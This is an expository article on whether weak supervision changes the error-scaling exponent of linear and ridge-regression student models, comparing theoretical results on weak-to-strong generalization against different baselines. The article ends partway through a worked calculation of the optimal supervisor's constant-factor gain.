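# Does weak supervision change the scaling exponent of linear student models?

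## What would it mean for weak supervision to change a scaling exponent?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a model trained on the outputs of a weaker model becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Burns and colleagues named it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), where they fine-tuned a GPT-4 model on labels from a GPT-2 model. The resulting model was clearly better than GPT-2 and roughly as good as GPT-3.5.

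Theorists have since looked for the same effect in models simple enough to solve mathematically, especially linear regression. Two of their results seem to contradict each other. *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) proves that even an ideal supervisor does not change the rate at which the student's error falls with more data. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives cases in which the student's error falls at a faster rate than the supervisor's. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the papers compare the student to different baselines.

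### Linear regression with many features

A linear regression model predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. The features can be any fixed functions of the input, so the model can be highly non-linear in the pixels of a photograph and still be linear in its weights. Training changes only the weights. Wu and colleagues use random features, each of which is a fixed non-linear function of the input with randomly drawn parameters. The model's width, p, is the number of these features and is the measure of model size used here.

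Ordinary regression picks the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors on the training labels. With more features than examples, many choices of weights reproduce the labels exactly, including any noise in them. Ridge regression penalises large weights by adding λ times the sum of the squared weights to the quantity being minimised, where λ is the ridge penalty. A larger penalty makes the model less responsive to noise, but also to the weaker parts of the signal. As λ tends to zero, the regression becomes "ridgeless". If there are more features than examples, a ridgeless model fits every training label exactly, with the smallest weights that can do so.

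The measure of success is excess test error, which *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) defines as the mean squared error on new inputs minus that of the best possible weights. (The first author of that paper is Jingfeng Wu. "Wu and colleagues" alone means the 2026 paper, whose first author is Diyuan Wu.) If the label noise has variance 1 and a model's mean squared error on new inputs is 1.05, its excess test error is 0.05. No model can remove the remaining 1, because the noise in a new label is unpredictable.

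### The two-stage procedure

Wu and colleagues train two such models in sequence. They fit the first, the supervisor, to n_t inputs with true labels, using ridge regression with width p_t and penalty λ_t. Each true label is the value of an unknown target function plus random noise. They then use the supervisor's predictions on n_s fresh inputs as labels, with no added noise, and fit the second model, the student, to them using ridge regression with width p_s and penalty λ_s.

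The student trains only on its supervisor's labels, but its test error is measured against the original target function. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would therefore have the same error as the supervisor. To do better, it has to reproduce the supervisor's signal while avoiding some of the supervisor's mistakes.

This procedure has two sample sizes, the number of true labels, n_t, and the student's sample size, n_s, and "the error falls as data grow" could refer to either. Wu and colleagues study the error as a function of n_t and let everything else grow as a power of it. If n_s is n_t to the power 1.5, for example, then a supervisor trained on 10,000 true labels provides labels for a million student inputs. Ildiz and colleagues study the error as a function of n_s. In their main scaling result, the theorist can choose any weights for the supervisor, with full knowledge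 of the target, to minimize the student's error, so the supervisor need not be trained on data. Their student is ridgeless, and its labels are the supervisor's predictions plus fresh noise.

### A lower line and a steeper line

In many learning problems the error falls roughly as a power of the sample size:

error ≈ C × n^(−g)

Here C is the constant factor and g is the scaling exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log(error) = log(C) − g × log(n), so plotting error against n on logarithmic axes gives a straight line. C sets the line's height and g sets its steepness.

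An improvement in training can therefore lower the line or change its slope. The table compares three invented learners. The second has half the constant of the first, and the third has a worse constant but a better exponent.

| Training labels | C = 1, g = 0.4 | C = 0.5, g = 0.4 | C = 4, g = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.158 | 0.079 | 0.186 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.040 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.0086 |
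| 1,000,000 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 0.0004 |

To halve its error, a learner must multiply its data by 2 to the power 1/g, which is a factor of 5.7 at exponent 0.4 and 2.8 at exponent 2/3. Halving the constant at exponent 0.4 therefore lowers error as much as using 5.7 times the data, at every scale. The steeper line has the highest error of the three at 100 labels. At 10,000 labels, though, the learner with C = 1 and g = 0.4 would need about 14 times as much data to match it, and at a million labels more than 300 times as much.

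Some empirical evidence suggests that scaling exponents are hard to change. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on growing subsets of data for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The error followed power laws in all four domains, with exponents mostly between 0.07 and 0.35. Better architectures and optimisers reduced the error but did not appear to change the exponents. Later theory suggests that exponents can change in some settings. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) describes a model that achieves a better exponent on hard tasks by adapting its features during training. The linear students considered here have fixed features, so they cannot improve their exponents this way.

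An exponent also depends on how the experimenter changes the model as the data grow. In translation experiments by Hestness and colleagues, networks of two fixed sizes had exponents of 0.36 and 0.30, on curves that level off once the network runs out of capacity. When they chose the best network size for each amount of data, the exponent was about 0.13. In ridge regression, the exponent likewise depends on how the width and the penalty change with the sample size. A supervisor whose penalty shrinks too quickly has a worse exponent than it would with a well-chosen penalty on the same data and target, which leaves room for a student to improve on it.

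### Easy and hard targets

The scaling exponent a linear model can reach depends on two properties of the problem. The first is how the variance of the inputs is spread across feature directions, which are combinations of features. In real data, a few directions vary a lot from one input to the next, and most hardly vary at all. Under a power-law spectrum, the k-th most variable direction has variance k^(−α), where α is called the spectrum exponent. With α = 2, the tenth direction has a hundredth of the variance of the first. The theory requires α above 1 so that the total variance is finite. When α is large, a few directions dominate, so the data are in effect low-dimensional and easier to fit.

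The other property is how the target function spreads over those directions. Its signal energy along the k-th direction is k^(−(1 + 2αr)), where r is the target smoothness. Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021) explain in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* that a large r means the target is well aligned with the important directions of the data, so the task is simpler.

Suppose the inputs are small grey photographs, the leading directions are broad patterns of light and dark, and the late directions are fine texture. Whether the top half of the picture is brighter than the bottom half is then an easy target, because it depends almost entirely on the first few directions. The weave of a piece of cloth in the picture is a hard target. With α = 2, an easy target with r = 1 has only 0.002% of its energy beyond the first ten directions, while a hard target with r = 0.1 has 31% beyond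 the first ten and 5% beyond the first thousand. A model that has learned a thousand directions has therefore learned practically all of the easy target but still has a good deal of the hard one to learn.

The boundary r = 1/2 appears in several formulas. When r is above 1/2, a model with infinitely many features can express the target with weights whose squares have a finite sum, but when r is below 1/2 that sum diverges because the late directions need such large weights.

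*Error Scaling Laws for Kernel Classification under Source and Capacity Conditions* (2022) reports that these power laws are a reasonable approximation for several data sets, including MNIST's handwritten digits and Fashion MNIST's pictures of clothing. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) points to similar structure across a wide variety of modern data sets. These findings are decent support for assuming power laws in a model of learning, though exact power laws remain an idealisation.

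Measured exponents can differ greatly between easy and hard problems. *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* (Spigler, Geiger and Wyart, 2019) reports learning curves for kernel regression, which is linear regression on a very large or infinite set of fixed features. The error fell with exponent 0.4 when the task was to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST, and with exponent 0.1 when it was to separate two groups of five classes in CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. Two different kernels gave essentially the same exponents. At exponent 0.1, halving the error takes about 1,000 times the data.

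### Three baselines

The claim that the student's exponent improved is incomplete without a baseline. Three comparisons are in use, labeled A, B and C below.

**(A) The true-label student** is the same student trained on the same number of inputs, but with true labels instead of the supervisor's. A weakly supervised student that beats it has gained something from weak labels that true labels would not have given.

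**(B) The supervisor** is the comparison implied by the phrase "weak-to-strong generalization". A student that beats the supervisor is more accurate than the source of its own labels. The performance gap recovered, a common measure in experiments, is the share of the distance from B to A that the student covers.

**(C) The best any method could do with the same n_t true labels.** This is the minimax rate, the fastest decay of error that any procedure can guarantee for all problems of a given difficulty. With noisy labels, its exponent is 2αr / (1 + 2αr), by a lower bound that Wu, Bartlett and colleagues restate from earlier work. They also show that well-tuned ridge regression reaches this exponent only for r up to 1. Ridge regression doesn't benefit from target smoothness beyond r = 1, so its formulas use R, the smaller of r and 1, in place of r.

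Whether weak supervision changes the exponent can depend on what the same student is compared with. Suppose α = 2 and r = 1/2, the true labels are noisy, the models are very wide, and the student has as many inputs as the supervisor. Suppose also that the supervisor's penalty is too small, so it fits too much noise and its error falls with exponent 0.4. According to the formulas of Wu and colleagues, a student with a well-chosen penalty can then reach exponent 2/3. Compared with the supervisor (B), weak supervision has raised the exponent from 0.4 to 2/3. But it has not raised the exponent above that of a true-label student with the same penalty (A) or above the best possible exponent (C), since both are also 2/3.

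Ildiz and colleagues (2025) compare the weakly supervised student with a student trained on true labels (A), and show that an ideal supervisor cannot improve the exponent. Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the student with its supervisor (B), and show that the student's exponent can be better.

Wu and colleagues describe the 2025 theorem as the only earlier result on weak-to-strong generalization and scaling laws, and as a negative one. They attribute their own positive result to ridge penalties and over-parameterisation, meaning more features than the data require. Those do matter, since a ridgeless student has no penalty to tune, but the explanation seems incomplete because the baseline also changed. They also compare their students with C, and find that the best student matches it for r up to 1. Like Wu and colleagues, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) use the supervisor as their baseline in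 *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*. Under an assumption they do not prove, they derive a student whose error scales as the square of its supervisor's.

The exponent matters for weak-to-strong generalization because people hope to use the technique to supervise stronger models at scales nobody has tried yet. If training on weak labels instead of true ones increases the student's error by only a constant factor, a developer can compensate with a fixed multiple of data, and a small-scale experiment gives a fair estimate of the multiple needed at large scale. If weak labels reduce the student's exponent, that multiple grows without limit. The exponent also determines whether the student's advantage over its supervisor grows with scale. When the supervisor has exponent 0.4 and the student 2/3, every hundredfold increase in true labels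 multiplies the student's advantage by about 3.4, whereas a student with only a better constant keeps the same relative lead however many labels are added. Measuring accuracy at one small sample size does not distinguish a change in the constant from a change in the exponent.

### Notation

The two main papers assign opposite meanings to the subscripts s and t. Ildiz and colleagues write s for "surrogate", their word for the supervisor, and t for "target", their word for the student. Wu and colleagues write t for "teacher" and s for "student". The notation here follows Wu and colleagues, so t always marks the supervisor. The following translation is for readers of the 2025 paper by Ildiz and colleagues.

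| Quantity | Notation here | Ildiz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's sample size | n_t | m |
| Student's sample size | n_s | n |
| Ridge penalties | λ_t, λ_s | none in the main results |
| Variance of the k-th direction | k^(−α) | λ_i = i^(−α) |
| Signal energy in the k-th direction | k^(−(1 + 2αr)) | i^(−β) |
| Noise variance in the supervisor's training labels | τ_t² | σ_s² |
| Extra noise variance in the student's labels | none | σ_t² |

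Their λ is thus a variance and not a penalty, and their signal exponent β equals 1 + 2αr.

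## How fast does a linear model's error fall when the labels are true?

The supervisor and the true-label student (baseline A) are both ridge regressions trained on true labels. Their exponents depend on how the error of a single ridge regression changes with its sample size n, width p and ridge penalty λ.

*Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz, 2024) derives a deterministic equivalent for random features, meaning a non-random formula that approximates the random test error when the number of samples n and the number of features p are large. In typical settings the formula is off by a fraction of roughly 1/√n + 1/√p of the true error, ignoring logarithms. Because this margin is relative, the formula can still be used to find an exponent when the error is small, whereas a formula accurate only to within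 0.01 would be no use once the error had dropped to 0.0001. The proof assumes that the features are well concentrated around their averages, which many non-linear features violate, but the formula also matched simulations on 300 Fashion MNIST images.

The running example has α = 2 and r = 1/2, so the k-th direction has variance k^(−2) and signal energy k^(−3). The label noise has variance τ² = 1. The signal energies add up to 1.2, which is the excess test error of a model that always predicts zero.

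### How many directions a model fits

Ridge regression shrinks its estimate in every direction, but it shrinks the low-variance directions much more. On average it recovers this share of the k-th coefficient of the target:

s_k = k^(−α) / (k^(−α) + ν)

Here ν is the effective penalty. The model recovers a direction's coefficient almost completely if the direction's variance is far above ν, and hardly at all if it is far below. It recovers half the coefficient where k^(−α) = ν, which is at direction K = ν^(−1/α). If ν = 0.01 in the running example, then K = 10, and the model recovers 99% of the first coefficient, half of the tenth and 1% of the hundredth. Roughly speaking, the model fits K directions.

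The effective penalty depends on λ and on the amount of data. For a very wide model, it is the only positive solution of

n − λ/ν = D, where D = s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + …

This is a fixed-point equation because D is the sum of the recovered shares, and each share depends on ν. Rearranging it gives ν = λ/(n − D). The effective penalty ν is about λ/n, the ridge penalty per training example, when D is small compared with n, and much larger when D is close to n. It stays positive even if λ is zero, because a model with n examples cannot recover more than n directions' worth of signal.

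For a model with p random features, the equation of Defilippis and colleagues can be rearranged into

(n − D) × (1 − D/p) = λ/ν

Both factors on the left have to be positive, so D must stay below n and below p. With a power-law spectrum, D is K times a constant (about 1.6 when α = 2), so K cannot grow faster than n or p either. If neither of those limits binds, the left side is close to n, which gives ν ≈ λ/n and K ≈ (n/λ)^(1/α). Up to constant factors, then,

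K ≈ the smallest of n, p and (n/λ)^(1/α)

A model can run out of data, run out of features, or have a penalty that stops it from fitting more. If p = n^q and λ = n^a, then K = n^z, where z is the smallest of 1, q and (1 − a)/α. The exponent z is the main quantity that Wu and colleagues use to compare a supervisor with its student. (Papers that average the squared errors instead of adding them up, including the one by Cui and colleagues, write λ for what is λ/n here.)

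### Bias and variance

The excess test error has two parts. The bias is the error of the average model, where the average is over all possible draws of the label noise. The variance is the additional error from the noise in the particular labels the model was trained on. For a very wide model, the formula for the total is

error = (B + τ²Ω) / (1 − Ω)

with

B = sum over k of (1 − s_k)² × k^(−(1 + 2αr))

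Ω = (1/n) × sum over k of s_k²

B is the signal energy the model fails to recover, and Ω is the share of the noise variance that ends up in its predictions. The denominator arises because signal the model has not learned acts like extra label noise on the directions it does fit. The effective noise variance is therefore τ² plus the error itself, so error = B + Ω × (τ² + error), and solving for the error gives the formula. When K is much smaller than n, Ω is close to zero and the denominator has little effect.

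To find the size of the bias, split the sum at K. Beyond K the model misses nearly everything, and the energy out there is of order K^(−2αr). Before K it misses a share of about (k/K)^α of each coefficient. When r is below 1, the squares of these smaller losses add up to the same order, K^(−2αr). When r is above 1, they add up to K^(−2α), which is larger than the energy beyond K. Both cases fit into one expression with R, the smaller of r and 1:

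bias ≈ K^(−2αR)

The variance is simpler. With n noisy labels, the model estimates each coefficient with a variance of about τ²/n, and it estimates about K of them, so

variance ≈ τ² × K/n

In the running example the constants are easy to calculate. The bias is about 1/(2K²) and the variance about 0.79 × K/n. Fitting twice as many directions cuts the bias to a quarter and doubles the variance. (A narrow model has a further bias term that depends on its width, which is negligible for the very wide models considered here.)

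### The best penalty

With K = n^z, the bias falls with exponent 2αRz and the variance with exponent 1 − z. At large n the slower of the two determines the exponent of the total error. Raising z makes the bias fall faster and the variance fall more slowly, so the best choice makes the two exponents equal:

z = 1 / (1 + 2αR)

best ridge exponent = 2αR / (1 + 2αR)

In the running example 2αR = 2, so the best model fits about K = n^(1/3) directions and its error falls with exponent 2/3. This requires a penalty λ of about n/K² = n^(1/3), which grows with the sample size, although the penalty per example, λ/n, shrinks.

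The table evaluates the formula for this penalty and three others.

| Penalty λ | K at n = 1,000 | Bias at n = 1,000 | Variance at n = 1,000 | Error at n = 1,000 | Error at n = 1,000,000 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about n^0.6 | 4 | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.034 | 0.0020 | 0.4 |
| about n^(1/3) | 10 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.00013 | 2/3 |
| about n^(−0.2) | 63 | 0.0001 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.0031 | 0.4 |
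| zero | 637 | 0.000002 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The first and third models have the same exponent, but the first fits too few directions, so almost all of its error is missed signal, while the third fits too many, so almost all of its error is noise. The third model is the supervisor with exponent 0.4 and too small a penalty, used earlier to illustrate the three baselines. Its learning curve would look much like the first model's, but the mistakes in its labels would come mostly from noise rather than missed signal.

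A penalty that is wrong by a constant factor does not change the exponent. For example, fitting 2n^(1/3) directions instead of n^(1/3) raises the error by about a third at every sample size. The exponent falls only if the penalty is wrong by a factor that grows with n, which can easily happen. Suppose someone tunes the penalty at n = 1,000, finds that λ = 10 works well, and keeps that value as the data grow. K then grows like the square root of n, and the exponent is 1/2 instead of 2/3. At a million examples, the error is about twice what it could have been. If they keep λ/n fixed instead, K stays at 10 and the error never gets below 0.005.

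### Training without a penalty

For a very wide ridgeless model (λ = 0), the fixed-point equation becomes D = n, and the number of fitted directions K is proportional to the sample size. In the running example K is about 0.64n, so 1,000 examples give the 637 directions in the last row of the table.

Ildiz and colleagues use the same error formula for their ridgeless models and show that Ω tends to (α − 1)/α as n grows, which is 1/2 when α = 2. The share of the noise that gets into the predictions stays the same as the data set grows, because the number of directions the model uses grows as fast as the number of examples.

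What this does to the exponent depends entirely on the noise. If the labels have no noise, only the bias is left. Since K is proportional to n, the error falls like n^(−2αR), which is the fastest decay a ridge regression can have. In the running example the error is about 2.5/n², so the exponent is 2. If the noise variance is fixed, the error levels off at

τ² × Ω/(1 − Ω) = τ² × (α − 1)

and the exponent is zero. In the running example this plateau is at 1.0, which is hardly better than the 1.2 of a model that always predicts zero, and more data will not help. The plateau is lower when the spectrum decays slowly. With α = 1.2 it is only a fifth of the noise variance, because the noise spreads over a large number of directions that contribute little to the predictions.

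Ildiz and colleagues avoid the plateau by assuming that the noise variance shrinks as n grows, at least as fast as the noiseless error does. They say that fixed noise would swamp the part of the signal they want to study. This is a strong assumption, since collecting more labels does not usually make each one more accurate. It also means that their exponents cannot be compared directly with those of Wu and colleagues, who allow fixed noise. For the target in the running example, the true-label student of Ildiz and colleagues has exponent 2, while the best supervisor of Wu and colleagues has exponent 2/3. This difference comes from the noise, so it is not evidence about weak supervision.

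### From noiseless to noisy

Small, fixed label noise produces a learning curve with two different slopes. Cui and colleagues calculated that the slope for a ridgeless model changes at a sample size of about τ^(−1/(αR)), where the noise plateau becomes larger than the remaining bias. If the noise variance in the running example is one millionth instead of 1, the ridgeless error falls with exponent 2 up to about 1,600 examples, then levels off at one millionth.

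With the best penalty at each sample size, the error does not plateau, but its exponent still changes from 2αR at small n to 2αR/(1 + 2αR) at large n. In the running example with noise variance of one millionth, the exponent is 2 up to roughly a thousand examples and 2/3 from roughly a million. Between those sizes, the error does not follow a power law. Someone who measured the exponent at a few hundred examples would get 2, and extrapolating from it would overestimate how fast the error falls at large n.

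This crossover also explains why Spigler and colleagues, among others, had reported better exponents than the supposedly optimal ones from statistical theory. Cui and colleagues showed that the newer papers used noiseless labels, while most of the classical results assumed noisy labels and a tuned penalty.

They also tested the crossover on real data by adding artificial noise to the labels. They estimated α and r from the data instead of fitting the exponents to the learning curves, so agreement with the theory is more convincing. For one kernel on MNIST's odd and even digits, they found α = 1.2 and r = 0.15, which give predicted exponents of 0.36 without noise and 0.26 with noise and the best penalty. With no penalty and large noise, the predicted plateau appeared on both MNIST and Fashion MNIST. On Fashion MNIST, the error decayed and then reached the plateau within a single learning curve.

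The evidence for the exact value of the best noisy exponent, in the tuned case, is weaker than the evidence for the ridgeless plateau. On Fashion MNIST, only the noiseless exponent appeared over the range tested. On a data set of superconducting materials, the two predicted exponents were about 0.25 and 0.20, too close to tell apart.

The exponents for the best penalty have stronger mathematical support than the ridgeless ones. The guarantee of Defilippis and colleagues covers the best penalty but not a penalty of exactly zero. Ildiz and colleagues derive the ridgeless exponents by taking a formula that is exact when n and p grow in proportion and applying it to infinitely wide models. Cui and colleagues take a similar step and say that it is not fully rigorous, although their simulations agree closely with the result.

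### Very smooth targets

Ridge regression does not benefit from smoothness beyond r = 1, a limitation called saturation. This happens because ridge regression shrinks every direction, including the ones it could estimate almost perfectly.

Suppose α = 2, the target is very smooth (r = 2), and the model fits K = 10 directions. The target's energy beyond the tenth direction is about one billionth, so ignoring it adds almost no error. But the effective penalty is 0.01, so the model underestimates the first coefficient by about 1%. This adds a squared error of about one ten-thousandth, roughly 100,000 times the energy beyond the tenth direction. In general, shrinking the first coefficient adds an error of about K^(−2α), no matter how smooth the target is. A smaller penalty would reduce this error, but the model would then fit more directions and more noise.

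Researchers conjectured for decades that no choice of penalty could avoid this. Li, Zhang and Lin (2024), in *On the Saturation Effect of Kernel Ridge Regression*, proved it for kernel ridge regression, the limit of a very wide random-feature model. When the labels are noisy and r is at least 1, the error's exponent is at most 2α/(1 + 2α) for every fixed nonzero target, however the penalty per example shrinks with n.

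Methods other than ridge regression can do better on very smooth targets, up to the minimax exponent of baseline C, 2αr / (1 + 2αr), which has r where the ridge exponent has R. For 1/2 < r ≤ 1, Caponnetto and De Vito (2007) proved in *Optimal Rates for Regularized Least-Squares Algorithm* that ridge regression with a suitable penalty reaches this exponent on every problem in a class defined by α and r, and that no method can guarantee a better one over the whole class. This limit also applies to a student whose labels all derive from n_t true ones. Li and colleagues restate the limit for r = 1/2 and larger values, including those at which ridge regression does not reach it.

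A scaling exponent describes how error falls on one problem as the data grow. A minimax lower bound alone doesn't establish that rate for any single problem, because the hardest problem in the class could change with the sample size. Caponnetto and De Vito therefore added a second lower bound, in which the problem stays fixed while n increases.

For α = 2, the exponents compare as follows.

| Target smoothness r | Ridgeless, no noise | Ridgeless, fixed noise | Best ridge, fixed noise | Minimax, fixed noise |
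|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

With noisy labels and r up to 1, no method can improve on the exponent of a well-tuned ridge regression, only on the constant. A better exponent on smoother targets (r above 1) requires a method that shrinks the leading directions less, such as spectral cut-off, which keeps those directions at full strength and drops the rest.

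## Can an ideal supervisor beat true labels, and by how much?

An ideal supervisor can beat true labels. Ildiz and colleagues prove that a ridgeless student with more features than samples does better when trained on a well-chosen supervisor's labels than on true ones, unless every feature direction has the same variance. The gain is only a constant factor, so it doesn't change the scaling exponent. In the main example below, the best possible supervisor cuts the student's error by about 38% at every large sample size.

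Here n is the student's sample size, n_s. The theorist chooses the supervisor's weights knowing the target, the variances of the directions and n, but not the inputs the student will receive. The labels of both this student and the true-label student (baseline A) have noise of variance σ².

### The student's error in each direction

Let g_k be the supervisor's weight in direction k divided by the true weight. A supervisor with g_k = 1 everywhere gives true labels. Write e_k for the signal energy in direction k, s_k for the share of a coefficient that the student recovers on average, and ω for Ω/(1 − Ω), where Ω is again the sum of the s_k² divided by n. The risk formula of Ildiz and colleagues then becomes

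error = sum over k of e_k × [(1 − s_k g_k)² + ω (1 − s_k)² g_k²] + ω σ²

The term (1 − s_k g_k)² measures how far the student's average coefficient is from the true one. If the student recovers 80% of the coefficient in its training labels along some direction, a supervisor that inflates the true coefficient by 25% makes the student's average exactly right.

The term ω (1 − s_k)² g_k² measures spillover, which occurs when signal that the student fails to recover acts like label noise and corrupts the student's other coefficients. Spillover depends on the student's sample of inputs, so a supervisor with fixed weights cannot cancel it and can only reduce it by putting less signal into the directions that cause it.

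With true labels, the two terms add up to (1 − s_k)²/(1 − Ω). This sum can exceed 1, and then the student would have a lower error if its labels omitted that direction. With α = 2, where Ω is about 1/2, a very late direction adds nearly twice its own energy to the error, once as missed signal and once as spillover.

### The best supervisor

The multipliers do not interact, so the theorist can minimise the error one direction at a time. The result is Proposition 1 of the paper:

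g_k = s_k / (s_k² + ω (1 − s_k)²)

The remaining error in direction k, as a share of its energy, is

ω (1 − s_k)² / (s_k² + ω (1 − s_k)²)

The multiplier is above 1 when s_k > Ω and below 1 when s_k < Ω. Ildiz and colleagues write ζ_k for 1 − s_k, the share the student misses, so in their notation the multiplier crosses 1 at 1 − ζ_k = Ω.

The table shows the case α = 2 with n = 1,000, infinitely many features and no noise. The last three columns give the student's error as a share of each direction's signal energy. The mask is a simpler supervisor that keeps about the first 989 directions at their true weights and drops the rest.

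| Direction k | Share recovered, s_k | Best multiplier, g_k | Error, true labels | Error, best supervisor | Error, best mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.0012 | 0.0006 | 0.0012 |
| 400 | 0.72 | 1.21 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 637 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 1.01 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 1.65 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 1.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

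The multiplier peaks at about 1.21 where s_k equals the square root of Ω, around direction 410 here. Amplification is weaker in the leading directions because the student recovers those almost fully anyway, so there is little to correct. Beyond direction 637, the spillover outweighs the benefit of a stronger signal, and the multiplier falls towards zero.

The best multipliers depend only on the variances and on n. They do not depend on how hard the target is or on label noise, which adds ω σ² to the error whatever the supervisor does. But applying them requires the true weights, so nobody could build this supervisor without already having a better model than the student. It serves to bound what any fixed linear supervisor can achieve.

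### A supervisor with fewer features

The mask is closer to the usual idea of a weak supervisor because it has fewer features than its student. Ildiz and colleagues allow each multiplier to be only 0 or 1 and ask which directions to keep. If the supervisor drops direction k, the student loses e_k, the energy in that direction. If it keeps the direction, the student loses e_k (1 − s_k)²/(1 − Ω). The best mask therefore drops a direction when (1 − s_k)² is above 1 − Ω (Proposition 3). Because a mask cannot shrink directions, it keeps some that the best supervisor would shrink, which are directions 637 to about 989 in the table.

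This shows that a model with strictly fewer features can provide better labels than the true ones. However, a mask is always more accurate than its student. The mask's test error is the energy it drops, and the student's error is that energy plus a positive amount for the directions the mask keeps. The mask is weak only in its number of features, so there is no weak-to-strong generalization by baseline B, which compares the student with its supervisor.

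The same is true of the best supervisor when α is at least 2. When α is below 2, the best supervisor can be less accurate than its student. With α = 1.2 and a very smooth target (r above 1), the student's error is about a fifth of its supervisor's, according to the formulas. This supervisor's errors are overstatements by design, and the student's shrinkage cancels most of them.

A mask also has to suit the student's sample size. The one in the table is best for a student with 1,000 inputs. If a student with 100,000 inputs learned from the same mask, its error could not fall below the target's total signal energy beyond direction 989. For a target with signal energy k^(−1.5) in direction k, that limit is about 0.064. True labels would bring the same student's error down to 0.013.

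To explain their image-classification test on CIFAR-10, Ildiz and colleagues suggest that ordinary weak models fail to beat true labels because they do not select features in this way.

### When there is nothing to gain

If all p directions have the same variance, the student recovers the same share, n/p, in each. Ω is then also n/p, so every direction is at the switching point and every best multiplier is 1. Amplifying the labels would improve the student's average coefficients, but the extra spillover would add at least as much error as this removes. The gain therefore depends on the student recovering a larger share in some directions than in others.

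There is also nothing to gain once the student has more samples than features (Proposition 2). Ordinary regression then recovers every coefficient of its supervisor without shrinkage, and the student's error is

error of the supervisor + σ² p/(n − p)

Any departure from the true weights now only does harm. This is the classical setting, where a theorist would expect true labels to be best. A supervisor can beat true labels only when the student distorts what it learns, because distorted labels can then compensate for the student's distortion.

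An appendix to the paper extends the analysis to ridge students by replacing the effective penalty with the one for ridge regression. Ildiz and colleagues say that their results on the best supervisor carry over directly, and most do, but the claim about equal variances does not. A ridge penalty shrinks every coefficient further, and inflated labels can offset that. For example, a student might have 1,000 features of equal variance, 500 samples, no noise, and a penalty large enough that it recovers a quarter of each coefficient. The best supervisor then multiplies every weight by 1.75, which lowers the student's error from 64% of the signal energy to 56%. A ridgeless student trained on true labels would have an error of 50%, so the supervisor only partly offsets a badly chosen penalty.

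### Why the exponent stays the same

For a ridgeless student without noise, the error on true labels falls with exponent 2αR, where R is the smaller of r and 1. Ildiz and colleagues show that neither the best supervisor nor the best mask changes this exponent. The argument starts with how the effective penalty ν depends on n.

The recovered shares must add up to n. Since they fall steadily with k, their sum lies between an integral and the same integral minus 1. For a power-law spectrum the integral has a closed form, which gives (Proposition 4)

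ν ≈ (π / (α sin(π/α)))^α × n^(−α)

with a relative error of order 1/n. The number of fitted directions, K = ν^(−1/α), is therefore proportional to n, while Ω tends to (α − 1)/α.

Once Ω has settled, both thresholds for the supervisor are fixed values of s_k. Since s_k depends only on k/K, the cut-offs also grow linearly in n (Proposition 5). With α = 2, the best supervisor switches from amplifying to shrinking at direction 0.64n, and the best mask drops every direction beyond 0.99n. As the student gets more data, the supervisor keeps the same shape but stretches over proportionally more directions.

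For the mask and a target with r below 1, the result (Proposition 7) follows from these cut-offs. The energy beyond a fixed multiple of n is a constant times n^(−2αr), and true labels give an error of the same order. The mask reduces the error from the late directions without changing its order, and leaves the error from the earlier directions unchanged.

The best supervisor has more freedom, so its error needs a lower bound (Proposition 6). Ildiz and colleagues drop the average-coefficient term from the error and keep only the spillover. This bound would be uninformative for an arbitrary supervisor, because a supervisor with all its weights at zero causes no spillover. They therefore insert the best supervisor's multipliers and look only at the directions between its cut-off and the mask's. In that band the student's spillover is at least a fixed share of the signal energy, which is of order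 n^(−2αr), so the error cannot fall any faster than that. It cannot fall more slowly either, because the true weights are one of the possible choices of supervisor.

The minimised error formula gives the same bound with a shorter derivation. In every direction beyond K, even the best supervisor leaves the student with an error of at least Ω times that direction's energy. With α = 2, the error is at least half the energy beyond direction 0.64n. The best labels cannot help much there because the student has too few examples to learn those directions.

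For very smooth targets (r above 1), hardly any energy lies that far out, so the error comes from the leading directions. With true labels, shrinkage and spillover together produce an error of about αν² times the energy of the first direction. The supervisor can correct the average shrinkage by inflating its weights slightly, which reduces the error to (α − 1)ν² times that energy. Because ν is proportional to n^(−α), both errors fall with exponent 2α.

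These results assume label noise that shrinks with n at least as fast as the noiseless error.

### How large the constant is

Ildiz and colleagues prove that the error strictly decreases. They do not calculate the factor by which it decreases at large n, but this follows from their formulas.

Take α = 2 and signal energy k^(−1.5), so that 2αr = 0.5 and r = 1/8. Assume infinitely many features and no noise, and let u = k/K. The student's error in direction k, as a share of its energy, is 2u⁴/(1 + u²)² on true labels and u⁴/(1 + u⁴) with the best supervisor. Multiplying each share by k^(−1.5) and integrating over all directions gives

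- 3.33 × K^(−1/2) for true labels
- 2.13 × K^(−1/2) for the best mask
- 2.05 × K^(−1/2) for the best supervisor

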